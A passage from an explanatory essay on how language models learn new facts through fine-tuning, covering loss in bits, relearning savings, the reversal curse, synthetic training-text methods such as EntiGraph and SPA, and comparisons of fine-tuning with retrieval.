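The results also don't place the new facts in any one component. Training the gate and up matrices without the down matrices fitted 24% of the Unknown facts, training the down matrices without the other two fitted 9%, and training all three fitted 94%. The components seem to have to change together. Even if fine-tuning stores new facts mainly in the feed-forward layers, pre-training may have stored the old ones differently.

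The paper is not entirely consistent about attention either. According to an appendix, training the whole attention block fails to protect held-out facts, and only training a single matrix within it does. But in the results table, training the whole block protected them best.

### What a fact costs in bits

The two stages make sense once we look at what training is trying to reduce. For each question $q$ with answer $a$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer:

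$$\ell = -\log_2 p(a \mid q)$$

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains the unit with two people who have identical copies of the model. One knows the answer and sends it to the other, using a code with shorter messages for answers to which the model gives a higher probability. An answer with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to send, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10 bits.

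Suppose that before fine-tuning a model replies with a bare answer half of the time and rambles the other half. If it knows the fact, the bare answer is practically always right, so the right answer has a probability of about 1/2. If it doesn't know the fact and spreads its guesses evenly over 512 candidates, the right answer has a probability of 1/2 × 1/512, or 1/1024. Its cost has two parts:

$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{1024} \;=\; \underbrace{-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{format: 1 bit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{512}\right)}_{\text{fact: 9 bits}}$$

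In a data set like the half-and-half one in the PaLM 2-S experiment, with 3,071 Known and 3,071 Unknown facts, these made-up probabilities give a total loss of 3,071 bits on the Known answers and 30,710 bits on the Unknown ones. Learning to give a bare answer every time is a single adjustment that removes one bit from every example, leaving almost no loss on the Known answers and 27,639 bits on the Unknown ones. The model has to reduce the remaining loss one fact at a time, because learning one arbitrary fact helps little with another.

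An Unknown example raises the score of its own answer more than a Known example does. Under this loss, the increase is proportional to $1-p$, which is about 0.999 for the Unknown fact and 0.5 for the Known one. But the Unknown answer's score has to rise much further, and training on the other examples hardly raises it.

How much one example helps another depends on the directions in which they move the weights. If the model takes a small training step on example $j$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on example $i$ changes by approximately

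$$\Delta \ell_i \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla \ell_j$$

where the gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in weight space in which that example's loss rises fastest. While the model is still learning the format, the gradients have a large part in common and every example helps every other. What is left for the Unknown facts afterwards is largely specific to each one, so the product is small and steps on other examples do little. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the equivalent result for a whole training run: the gain on a question builds up over time from this overlap between examples, weighted by the errors that still remain. In ten epochs of 6,142 examples, the model practises the format 61,420 times and Benedict's county ten times.

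The difference between known and unknown facts is easiest to see during the first pass through the data, when the model meets each fact for the first time. If we record the loss on each answer just before training on it, the Unknown answers in our example should fall from 10 bits to 9 as the model learns the format, then stay there, since each new fact is as surprising as the last. Only repetition can reduce the remaining 9 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* uses losses recorded in this way to measure what a model has learned, and likewise separates a brief early effect of format learning from the acquisition of a capability. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) shows how to read such a record as a graph, in which the area between the loss curve and its final level is the number of bits used to describe the final model. A format adjustment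 shared by many examples makes that area small, because the curve drops almost at once.

*Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence that Known facts help each other. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone and then sorted all the facts again. Of the WeaklyKnown facts, 31% had risen to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown without appearing in the training data, compared with 3% of the Unknown ones. Chance accounts for some of this, since one lucky greedy answer can move a WeaklyKnown fact up to MaybeKnown. But Li and colleagues also sorted the facts twice without fine-tuning in between, and concluded that fine-tuning caused a large part of the change.

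The split into format and fact is too simple. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on HighlyKnown facts alone, its accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts fell from around 16% to 4 or 5%. Accuracy should have risen if the model only needed to learn the format to answer questions about Known facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model had adopted a way of retrieving facts that works for firmly stored ones but makes faintly stored ones harder to reach. Training on Known examples may therefore teach the model how to look for an answer as well as how to phrase it, and the best way to look may depend on how well the model knows the fact.

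### Other possible causes of the delay

The difference in speed follows partly from the definitions. The model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly, so it should fit them quickly. The slow fitting of Unknown facts is more informative, but several factors besides missing knowledge could contribute to it.

One possible reason unknown facts are fitted more slowly is that the names in them are obscure. Unknown facts tend to involve rare names, and a model may represent a rare name so vaguely that it has trouble attaching any new fact to it. Teaching a model new facts about both famous and obscure subjects and comparing the speeds would test this directly, but neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues did so. The closest evidence comes from the places Kaplan and colleagues invented. They made some of the names by recombining pieces of real ones (Bergadena, from Bergamo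 and Pasadena), used random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee for the others, and assigned each place a real country. The model fitted every one of these facts, in sets ranging from a thousand to a million, under both kinds of name. A model can evidently learn a fact about a name that is new to it. But the researchers compared the end results, not the time taken, so an unfamiliar name might still slow learning down.

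Facts about invented places are also certain to be unknown to the model, while real facts labelled Unknown may not be. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 3% of Unknown facts rose (2,459 of 71,855), and for LLaMA3-8B the figure was 8%. They attribute such cases to the model inferring new knowledge from what it had practised. For arbitrary facts, it seems at least as likely that the model had already stored the answer or guessed it, particularly as they accepted any reply that contained the right answer. If the model fits these mislabelled facts quickly, the true gap in speed between Known and Unknown facts is wider than the measured one.

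Known and unknown facts may also differ in the length and frequency of their answers. A long answer gives the model more tokens to get right, and a common one, such as "rock" for a type of music, has a high probability from the start. Gekhman and colleagues balanced the relations but not the length or frequency of the answers within each relation. Kaplan and colleagues used relations with mostly short answers and still found a large gap, but they do not mention balancing the relations. If their four relations were of roughly similar size, capitals made up more than half of the Unknown facts in their development data and only about a quarter of the HighlyKnown ones. Some of the delay in their experiment could come from capitals being harder to learn than countries and languages.

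The length of the delay depends on the training settings. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their experiments with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower and report that the conclusions held, although their chart for the higher rate shows test accuracy, not fitting speed. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the answers the model gave early in training, and when the penalty was strong, the model needed many more epochs to learn the Unknown facts. A specific figure, such as 20 epochs for Unknown facts, therefore can't be a general finding, but the claim that they take longer than Known facts under the same settings is much more likely to hold up.

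The number of exposures is the easiest of these concerns to dismiss, at least within fine-tuning. Both teams showed the model every example once per epoch, so Known and Unknown facts appeared equally often. Their exposure did differ in pre-training, but the two classes are meant to capture that difference.

### Savings in relearning

Psychologists have long used the speed of learning to look for memories that a person cannot report. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. If the first learning took time $T_1$ and the second took $T_2$, the savings are

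$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1}$$

If a list took Ebbinghaus 20 minutes to learn and 12 to relearn, the savings were 40%. The syllables were meaningless, so he could not work them out, and the time saved was a sign that he still remembered something of the list.

Neural networks show a similar effect. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network to link 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings. After 1,300 passes, it had learned every pair perfectly. They then trained it on five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on half of the original pairs, the other half improved almost as fast as the retrained half in the early passes. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten of the original pairs.

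Each association in such a network is spread over many weights, so retraining on a few associations moves all the weights back towards their former values, which restores the other associations. Hinton and Plaut measured the transfer from one association to another by the cosine of the angle between their directions of steepest descent. The same overlap between gradients determines whether one fine-tuning example helps another. They showed that, for a simple network, recovery requires both this overlap and a starting point that bears a special relation to the old solution, such as that solution with random noise added. A network that had never learned the associations would have no old solution to return to.

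Fine-tuning on Known facts gives results much like Hinton and Plaut's. The model fits the facts quickly, and it also gets better at answering questions about Known facts outside the training data. Hinton and Plaut could attribute the improvement in untrained associations to old memories because their associations were random, with no common format for the network to learn. Questions and answers do have a common format, and learning it can produce the same kind of improvement, so these results alone don't show that the speed is savings from a surviving trace of the pre-trained fact.

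Ebbinghaus also compared two rounds of learning with the same kind of material, and he knew when the first had taken place. The fine-tuning experiments compare different facts, and nobody recorded how long the model took to learn the Known ones in pre-training. A closer equivalent would be to teach a model a set of invented facts, train it on other material until it can no longer produce them, and then teach them again alongside a matched set it has never seen. The matched set would show how much of the speed comes from familiarity with the task, and any extra speed on the old facts would be savings in Ebbinghaus's sense.

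## What a newly trained fact needs before the model can use it

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S answered "Hubbard County" when asked where Benedict is located. But the question was worded exactly as it had been in training. Someone who had really learned the fact could also answer a reworded question, or name a place in Hubbard County.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish memorising a sentence from knowing a fact. A model that knows a fact has stored it independently of the original wording and can use it in other contexts. They therefore test each fact about a person using sentences about that person that were not in the training data.

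An invented fact shows what such tests involve. Anya Briar Forger is a made-up person in the first of two studies discussed here by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. She was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied Communications at MIT, and worked for Meta Platforms. Suppose we fine-tune a model on a single question about her employer, the one in the first row of this table:

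| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for? | Meta Platforms |
| Reworded | Who was Anya Briar Forger's employer? | Meta Platforms |
| Reversed | Which Communications graduate, born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, worked for Meta Platforms? | Anya Briar Forger |
| Multi-step | In what year was Anya Briar Forger's employer founded? | 2004 |

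A correct answer to the trained question shows only that the model fits the training example. The reversed question gives the description and asks for the name. The multi-step question requires a second fact, the year Meta was founded, which the model probably learned in pre-training. A fact is usable to the extent that the model also passes the last three tests.

### A hundred thousand invented biographies

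Allen-Zhu and Li studied when a model can answer questions about something it has only read. They invented 100,000 people, picking each person's details at random, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. The sentences gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and each sentence used one of about 50 templates.

They pre-trained a small GPT-2-style model, with 124 million weights, from scratch on all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model how to answer such questions, but the answers in the test had to come from the biographies, so any success would mean that fine-tuning had revealed facts the model learned in pre-training.

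The model memorised the biographies almost perfectly when each person had only one and its sentences always came in the same order. When it continued a biography, it got the first token of each detail right more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, however, it answered only 9.7% of test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came straight after the name in these biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a model with 682 million weights, 1,350 passes through the biographies and many fine-tuning settings, without success.

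More varied biographies changed the result:

| Biographies of each person in pre-training | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five in different wordings and random orders | 96.6% |

The model and training settings stayed the same, so the variety of the text is the likely cause. Reordering the same sentences helped more than rewording them.

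To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When each person had one fixed biography, a classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict "Meta Platforms" from all the details before it, such as the birth date, Princeton, MIT and Communications. A question supplies only Forger's name, so most of those cues are missing. When each person had five varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could predict all six details almost perfectly from the first point tested, before the biography had given any of them. Because shuffling changes which details come before the employer, the name is the only cue that is always present.

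By Calderon and colleagues' definition, the model trained on one fixed biography per person probably encodes Forger's employer, since it can complete the text. Yet fine-tuning on questions about thousands of other people did not make the fact accessible. A low score after fine-tuning therefore does not show that the weights lack the knowledge.

The order of training matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into pre-training, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even though each person had only one biography. The model seems to have learned facts from the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies.

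These were small models trained only on biographies, and the variation was introduced during pre-training. A model pre-trained on web text may cope better with a new fact in a single wording, because it has already been trained on varied descriptions of many people. Allen-Zhu and Li found some support for this. When they added extra biographies for only some of the people, accuracy also rose for the people who still had just one.

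### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a large pre-trained model learns new facts in fine-tuning. They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about them. For 30 facts, the name came before the description, and for another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

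They then tested the model with prompts that were not in the training data. When the description came first in both training and test, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first in both, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the test reversed the training order, accuracy fell to 0.1% for facts trained with the description first and 0.0% for facts trained with the name first. For the facts trained with the name first, the model also gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the description.

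These results show that fine-tuning can teach a model new facts that it can use even when they are reworded. GPT-3 could not have learned about the celebrities in pre-training because they did not exist, and it answered questions in forms it had not trained on. But it could use the facts in only one direction.

The failure is odd from the point of view of probability theory. If $n$ is a name and $d$ the matching description, Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

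$$P(n \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid n)\,P(n)}{P(d)}$$

If the model's probabilities followed this rule, raising $P(d \mid n)$ would also raise $P(n \mid d)$, as long as $P(n)$ and $P(d)$ stayed about the same. But ordinary training doesn't enforce the rule. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains it to continue from his name but not to produce his name from a description.

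Berglund and colleagues tried several remedies, including a larger data set and training examples of other facts in both orders, but none worked. Later researchers had more success by changing the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. It also reports that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversals. The curse is best understood as a result of training on text in one direction, and it need not affect every language model.

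It probably also differs from the trouble with reversed questions that Calderon and colleagues found in recent models. Those models had pre-trained on real facts that may have appeared in both orders, so they could have stored the reverse link but failed to recall it. In the GPT-3 experiment, there was no sign of a reverse link even in the probabilities.

Other uses of a fact are difficult as well. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) compared retrieving a detail about a person with classifying it (for example, as odd or even), comparing it with someone else's, and searching for the person it belongs to. Models were very good at retrieval but struggled with even simple classification. Their accuracy at searching for the person was virtually 0%, even when they had stored the facts perfectly. So a model might give Forger's birth date correctly and still be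 unable to say whether she was born in an even-numbered month. Writing out the date first might help, since the model could then work from its own text.

### Learning from the prompt and from fine-tuning

GPT-4 can reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so it does not lack the necessary logic. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a data set with putting the data set in its prompt. They used invented facts and measured which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

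With Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts in its prompt, the model reversed them almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on those facts instead, it scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen as answers in training, so its score reflects a bias towards those names as well as a failure to learn the reversed facts.

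The gap was smaller on invented comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and when the facts formed part of a larger system. For the second case, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense (dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes"), and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Fine-tuning on these articles produced some correct reversals. The researchers suggest that related statements provide another route to the answer. If a model learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second statement may help it connect eagles back to birds.

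Putting the material in the prompt still gave better results on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts. Neither method did well when the training data said only what larger category a category belonged to and the model had to infer the rest.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They gave a language model the original statements, had it write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and putting the original data in the prompt, and sometimes fine-tuning did better.

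The instructions for writing the extra text included examples of reversals, so the new training data probably stated many of the tested facts in reversed form. The inference took place when the extra text was written, and fine-tuning then stored the result. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model had learned to reverse facts itself. Storing the result may be good enough for someone who wants a model to use a new fact, but the training text has to include the fact in the forms the model will need.

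### Turning a document into training text

Writing out every useful form of every fact would take a person a long time, so researchers have language models do it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) expand a small set of documents into a much larger one, then train an existing model to predict the new text. They call this continued pre-training because the model predicts ordinary text rather than answers to questions, but it still counts as fine-tuning in the broad sense used here.

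Their method, EntiGraph, would process Forger's biography as follows:

1. A language model reads the biography and lists the people, places and concepts in it. It might list seven items: Forger, her birth date, Princeton, MIT, Communications, Meta Platforms and Menlo Park.
2. A program forms every pair and every group of three from the list. Seven items give 21 pairs and 35 groups of three.
3. For each of these 56 combinations, the language model gets the biography again and writes about how the items are related in it. For Princeton and Meta Platforms, it might write that Meta Platforms employed Anya Briar Forger, who had grown up in Princeton.
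4. The model that is to learn the facts trains on all 56 texts, mixed with general text to protect its other abilities.

The sentence about Princeton and Meta Platforms adds no new information, but it puts the employer before the name, which helps the model answer reversed questions. It also joins two details that the biography gives in separate sentences, which helps with multi-step questions.

Yang and colleagues used EntiGraph with GPT-4 to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals without giving it access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the originals alone lowered its accuracy. Simple paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly as their number grew. *Continually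 self-improving AI* (2026) likewise treats plain continued pre-training on a small set of documents as ineffective and recommends expanding the documents first.

GPT-4 wrote the text, so its existing knowledge may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Without the documents, GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the much smaller Llama model did after training.

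Yang and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why the expansion works. They treat knowledge as a set of links between items and assume that a model learns only the links its training text states. If the source links A with B and B with C, a model trained on the source learns those two links but not the one between A and C. A synthetic text can state the missing link. After $t$ synthetic texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

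$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the source states, and $C$ depends on how many more can be deduced from it. The links fall into groups that appear at different rates. $\mu(k)$ is the share of links in group $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that the next text supplies a particular link from that group. Accuracy rises quickly at first because most texts add something new, then more slowly as more of them repeat what the model has already seen. It levels off once the synthetic text contains everything that can be deduced from the source.

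This curve closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens. But a formula with so many adjustable quantities could fit many smooth curves, so the fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

### How much text, and how varied

Other methods give the model more choice over the training text. In Active Reading, introduced in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a document and proposes ways of studying it, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to something it already knows. It then applies each one to the document, and the results become training text. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, with the same seven instructions for every document. A language model explains the key concepts, draws up a mind map, works out implications, writes difficult questions with answers, invents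 a case study, writes a discussion between two readers, and explains the material as a teacher would.

The table gives results for models of 7 or 8 billion weights answering without the documents. The rows use different questions, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

| Method | Source documents | Training text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 265 articles and short books | 455 million tokens | 39.5% | 56.2% |
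| Active Reading | Wikipedia articles for 3,449 questions | About 4 billion words | 7.4% | 66.3% |
| SPA | 200 Wikipedia passages | 120 million tokens | 31.3% | 91.3% |
| SPA | 609 articles, with multi-step questions | 15 million tokens | 60.9% | 86.6% |

SPA reached 57.0% on the same documents as EntiGraph, using the same amount of training text, though a cheaper model wrote it. SPA's result on the 200 Wikipedia passages is the most impressive, because Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own training text and so had no stronger model to learn from. After training, it answered almost as well without the passages as it did with them in its prompt (91.4%).

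To get that result, Tang and colleagues generated 3,200 texts per passage, which turned a passage of about 150 tokens into about 600,000. An earlier method called SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text, had used only five texts per passage. Accuracy was 58.2% with five texts and 70.7% with 27.

The amount and variety of training text both seem to matter, although their effects are hard to separate. With 120 million tokens, plain rephrasing reached 86.9% accuracy, only about four points below SPA, so much of the gain did not depend on the seven instructions. However, SEAL stalled at 74.2% with the same amount of text. Tang and colleagues found that its texts had become highly repetitive, which suggests that quantity alone is not enough. They also compared the seven instructions at a fixed 22 million tokens. Each instruction alone gave an accuracy between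 79.0% and 85.5%, and all seven together gave 87.7%.

The Active Reading experiments support the same conclusion. Repeating the Wikipedia articles raised accuracy from 7.4% to only 15.9%, while paraphrasing them raised it to 25.7% and generated questions and answers raised it to 47.9%. Active Reading raised accuracy the most, even though the generated questions and answers covered more of the tested answers in a sample of 100 questions that Lin and colleagues checked. They think the model learned more from Active Reading because its text was more varied.

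### Which of these facts are new

Fine-tuning may not have conferred all of the facts behind these gains. Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia facts partly because every major model should have seen them several times in pre-training. Llama 3.1 8B may have stored some of them too weakly to recall, and Active Reading would then have strengthened or revealed them. SPA's 200 passages also come from Wikipedia, so the same doubt applies. But revealing old knowledge probably doesn't account for all of a 60-point gain in a model of this size, since the larger Gemma 3 27B encoded only about three-quarters of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

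Facts from after a model's pre-training avoid this problem. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida et al., 2025) tested Llama 2, whose pre-training data ended in September 2022, on 468 questions about 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024. Training on the articles alone improved its results modestly, and adding varied rewrites of the same articles improved them much more. The model could write useful rewrites itself. Some answers may have been guessable from earlier events, but the rewrites cannot have revealed existing knowledge of events that had not yet happened when the pre-training data ended.

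Together with GPT-3's answers about celebrities who never existed, this evidence shows that fine-tuning can confer facts, but making those facts usable tends to take many exposures in varied forms. The training required also grows with the amount to be learned. When Lin and colleagues added between 4 and 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training data, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in a large share of general text. Their largest run trained for four epochs on a trillion tokens of text generated from six million Wikipedia articles, plus a trillion tokens of general text. This raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3% to 23.5%. Training on new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones.

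PaLM 2-S received much less varied training. It saw the same question and answer about Benedict's county 50 times, and it saw each of its other Unknown facts in the same way. Its slow progress is evidence about learning from single question-answer pairs. We can't infer from it how quickly the model would have learned the county from 50 different texts about Benedict, or whether it could then have answered a question that started from Hubbard County.

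## Fine-tuning compared with retrieval as a way to supply new facts

A model that has never learned where Benedict is can still answer that question if its prompt includes a sentence placing Benedict in Hubbard County. Retrieval, which researchers usually call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), relies on this. The developer keeps documents in a searchable store instead of training the model on them, and a program fetches the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt each time somebody asks a question.

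Many studies have compared fine-tuning and retrieval on the same documents. Retrieval usually gives more correct answers, but some fine-tuned models have matched or beaten it, and the margin depends heavily on how the researchers set up each method.

### From question to passage to answer

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, use a simple form of retrieval, which would handle the question about Benedict like this:

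1. A program cuts the documents, say Wikipedia's articles on Minnesota, into short passages.
2. An embedding model, a separate network that converts text into a long list of numbers, processes every passage. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The program stores the results in an index.
3. When somebody asks where Benedict is located, the embedding model processes the question too, and the program finds the $K$ passages whose numbers match it best.
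4. The program puts those passages in front of the question, and the language model answers.

If $E(b)$ and $E(q)$ are the lists of numbers for a passage $b$ and a question $q$, the match between them is a dot product, and the model receives a longer prompt $\tilde q$ in place of $q$:

$$s(b,q) = E(b)\cdot E(q), \qquad \tilde q = b_1 \,\Vert\, b_2 \,\Vert\, \dots \,\Vert\, b_K \,\Vert\, q$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means joining texts end to end. Other systems match passages by the words they share with the question. Some add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates.

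Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it neither reveals nor confers a fact in the senses used here. Without the retrieved passage, the model goes back to guessing Louisiana or Texas. For this reason, *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) denies that retrieval is true knowledge injection. It adds that a model cannot reason natively over facts that stay outside its weights. That second claim is doubtful, since Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed and combined facts better when they were in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

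### News from after the cutoff

Ovadia and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Orca 2 7B. To be fairly sure that some of the facts were new to the models, they collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages, and 910 remained after a manual check. The researchers fine-tuned each model by continuing its pre-training on the passages. They also trained a version of each model on ten paraphrases of each passage.

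| Model | No help | Fine-tuned on passages | Fine-tuned with paraphrases | Retrieval | Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Fine-tuning on the passages alone barely helped two of the models and pushed Llama 2 below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding paraphrases helped all three, and accuracy kept rising as more were added, consistent with later work on varied wording. Retrieval still did far better. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval did worse than retrieval alone, perhaps because fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to use the retrieved passages.

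This test suited retrieval well. GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage that was in the index, and it was instructed to make the question specific enough to stand alone, which also makes the passage easier to find. The test was less favorable to fine-tuning because the models trained for at most five epochs. Even with ten paraphrases, they were trained on each passage in some form only about 50 times. Tang and colleagues later generated 3,200 texts per passage to get their best result. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of continued pre-training works less well than retrieval, but it doesn't show what a larger amount would do.

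The models also got many questions right without fine-tuning or retrieval, although the events were new to them. Ovadia and colleagues attribute this partly to reasoning and older knowledge. A model can sometimes pick the most plausible of four options without knowing what happened.

Ovadia and colleagues ran a second test on material that the models had probably met before, using exam questions from the MMLU collection in anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory. The gaps were much smaller than in the first test. On anatomy questions with no solved examples in the prompt, Mistral scored 55.6% on its own, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval. They write that retrieval was consistently better than fine-tuning alone. It scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons, and the exceptions were Llama 2 on astronomy and chemistry.

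Part of that lead comes from choosing $K$ with hindsight. The researchers tried one to five passages per question, and the comparison uses the best retrieval score in each case, although they found no reliable way to predict which number would work best. Orca 2 scored 63.7% on the anatomy questions with the best $K$ but 58.5% with four passages, less than with none. This matters for the exam questions, where the margins are small, but the lead on the news questions is too large for the choice of $K$ to explain.

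*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes widespread agreement among researchers that retrieval supplies knowledge more effectively than fine-tuning, especially knowledge that is less popular or specific to one field.

### Training on questions instead of articles

Fine-tuning did much better in Yang, Song and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), which tested three models that had finished pre-training before 2024. The researchers cut Wikipedia's descriptions of events in 2024 into 200-token chunks and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two multi-hop (multi-step) questions per chunk, for over 10,000 questions with four options each.

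Each model was fine-tuned in two ways. One was continued pre-training on the articles, and the other was supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek's questions, followed by a test on GPT-4's questions. The retrieval system searched for 20 passages, reranked them and gave the model the best four.

| Model | No help | Fine-tuned on articles | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
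| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

The models could not have learned about these events in pre-training. If the supervised scores measure knowledge of the events, fine-tuning gave the models the facts more effectively than retrieval did.

But supervised fine-tuning also trained the models in the test's format. It gave each model a new output layer trained to choose among the answer options, while the other versions had to choose by assigning a probability to the letter A, B, C or D. Without help, Mistral scored only slightly above chance this way, but it scored 48.1% on Ovadia and colleagues' news questions, where the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. The multi-step questions may be harder. The models may also have had trouble with the letters, in which case continued pre-training could have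 taught them facts that this test did not detect. Supervised models may also have learned to recognize the correct option by its style, since language models wrote the questions and may write correct options slightly differently from wrong ones.

Another difficulty is that the training and test questions overlap. DeepSeek and GPT-4 worked from the same short chunks, so many test questions must ask about facts that a training question already covered. That is legitimate if the aim is to teach the model those facts, but the training questions then resemble the test much more closely than a set of articles does.

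Yang, Song and colleagues also used LoRA, and only on parts of the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, their model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the new facts. The settings were different, so this result is only suggestive, but it makes it harder to believe that learning new facts alone produced a gain of over 50 points.

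Results on older material support the same conclusion. On QASC, a set of eight-option science questions, supervised fine-tuning raised the Instruct model's score from 39–46% to 85–87%, depending on the subject, while retrieval from 17 million science sentences raised it to 72–76%. Much of the science was probably in the model's pre-training data, and the test questions were not in the fine-tuning data, so a good part of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning the task or making old knowledge accessible.

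Training the model on questions about half of the 2024 events and testing it on the other half would separate these effects. Any gain on the second half must come from learning how to take the test, so only the extra gain on the first half would count as learning new facts. Giving the supervised model the retrieved passages would also help, so that both methods benefit from the same practice.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to that control. The aim was to teach Llama 3.1 8B the contents of QuALITY, the same 265 articles and short books that the EntiGraph researchers used. Training on machine-written documents about these texts worked better when the researchers mixed in unrelated questions and answers about patients' medical records. Those questions can only have taught the model how to use what it had learned. Questions about the texts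 themselves worked better still, so practice questions can teach both the facts and a way of answering.

### Matching retrieval

One way to reduce the problem of style is to have the model teach itself. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024), a model first writes questions and answers about a passage. The researchers then compare two versions of that model. The teacher is the original, with the passage in its prompt, and the student is a trainable copy without the passage. Training reduces the difference between the probabilities that the two assign to each token of the answer:

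$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c,q,a_{<i})\;\big\|\;\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q,a_{<i})\big)$$

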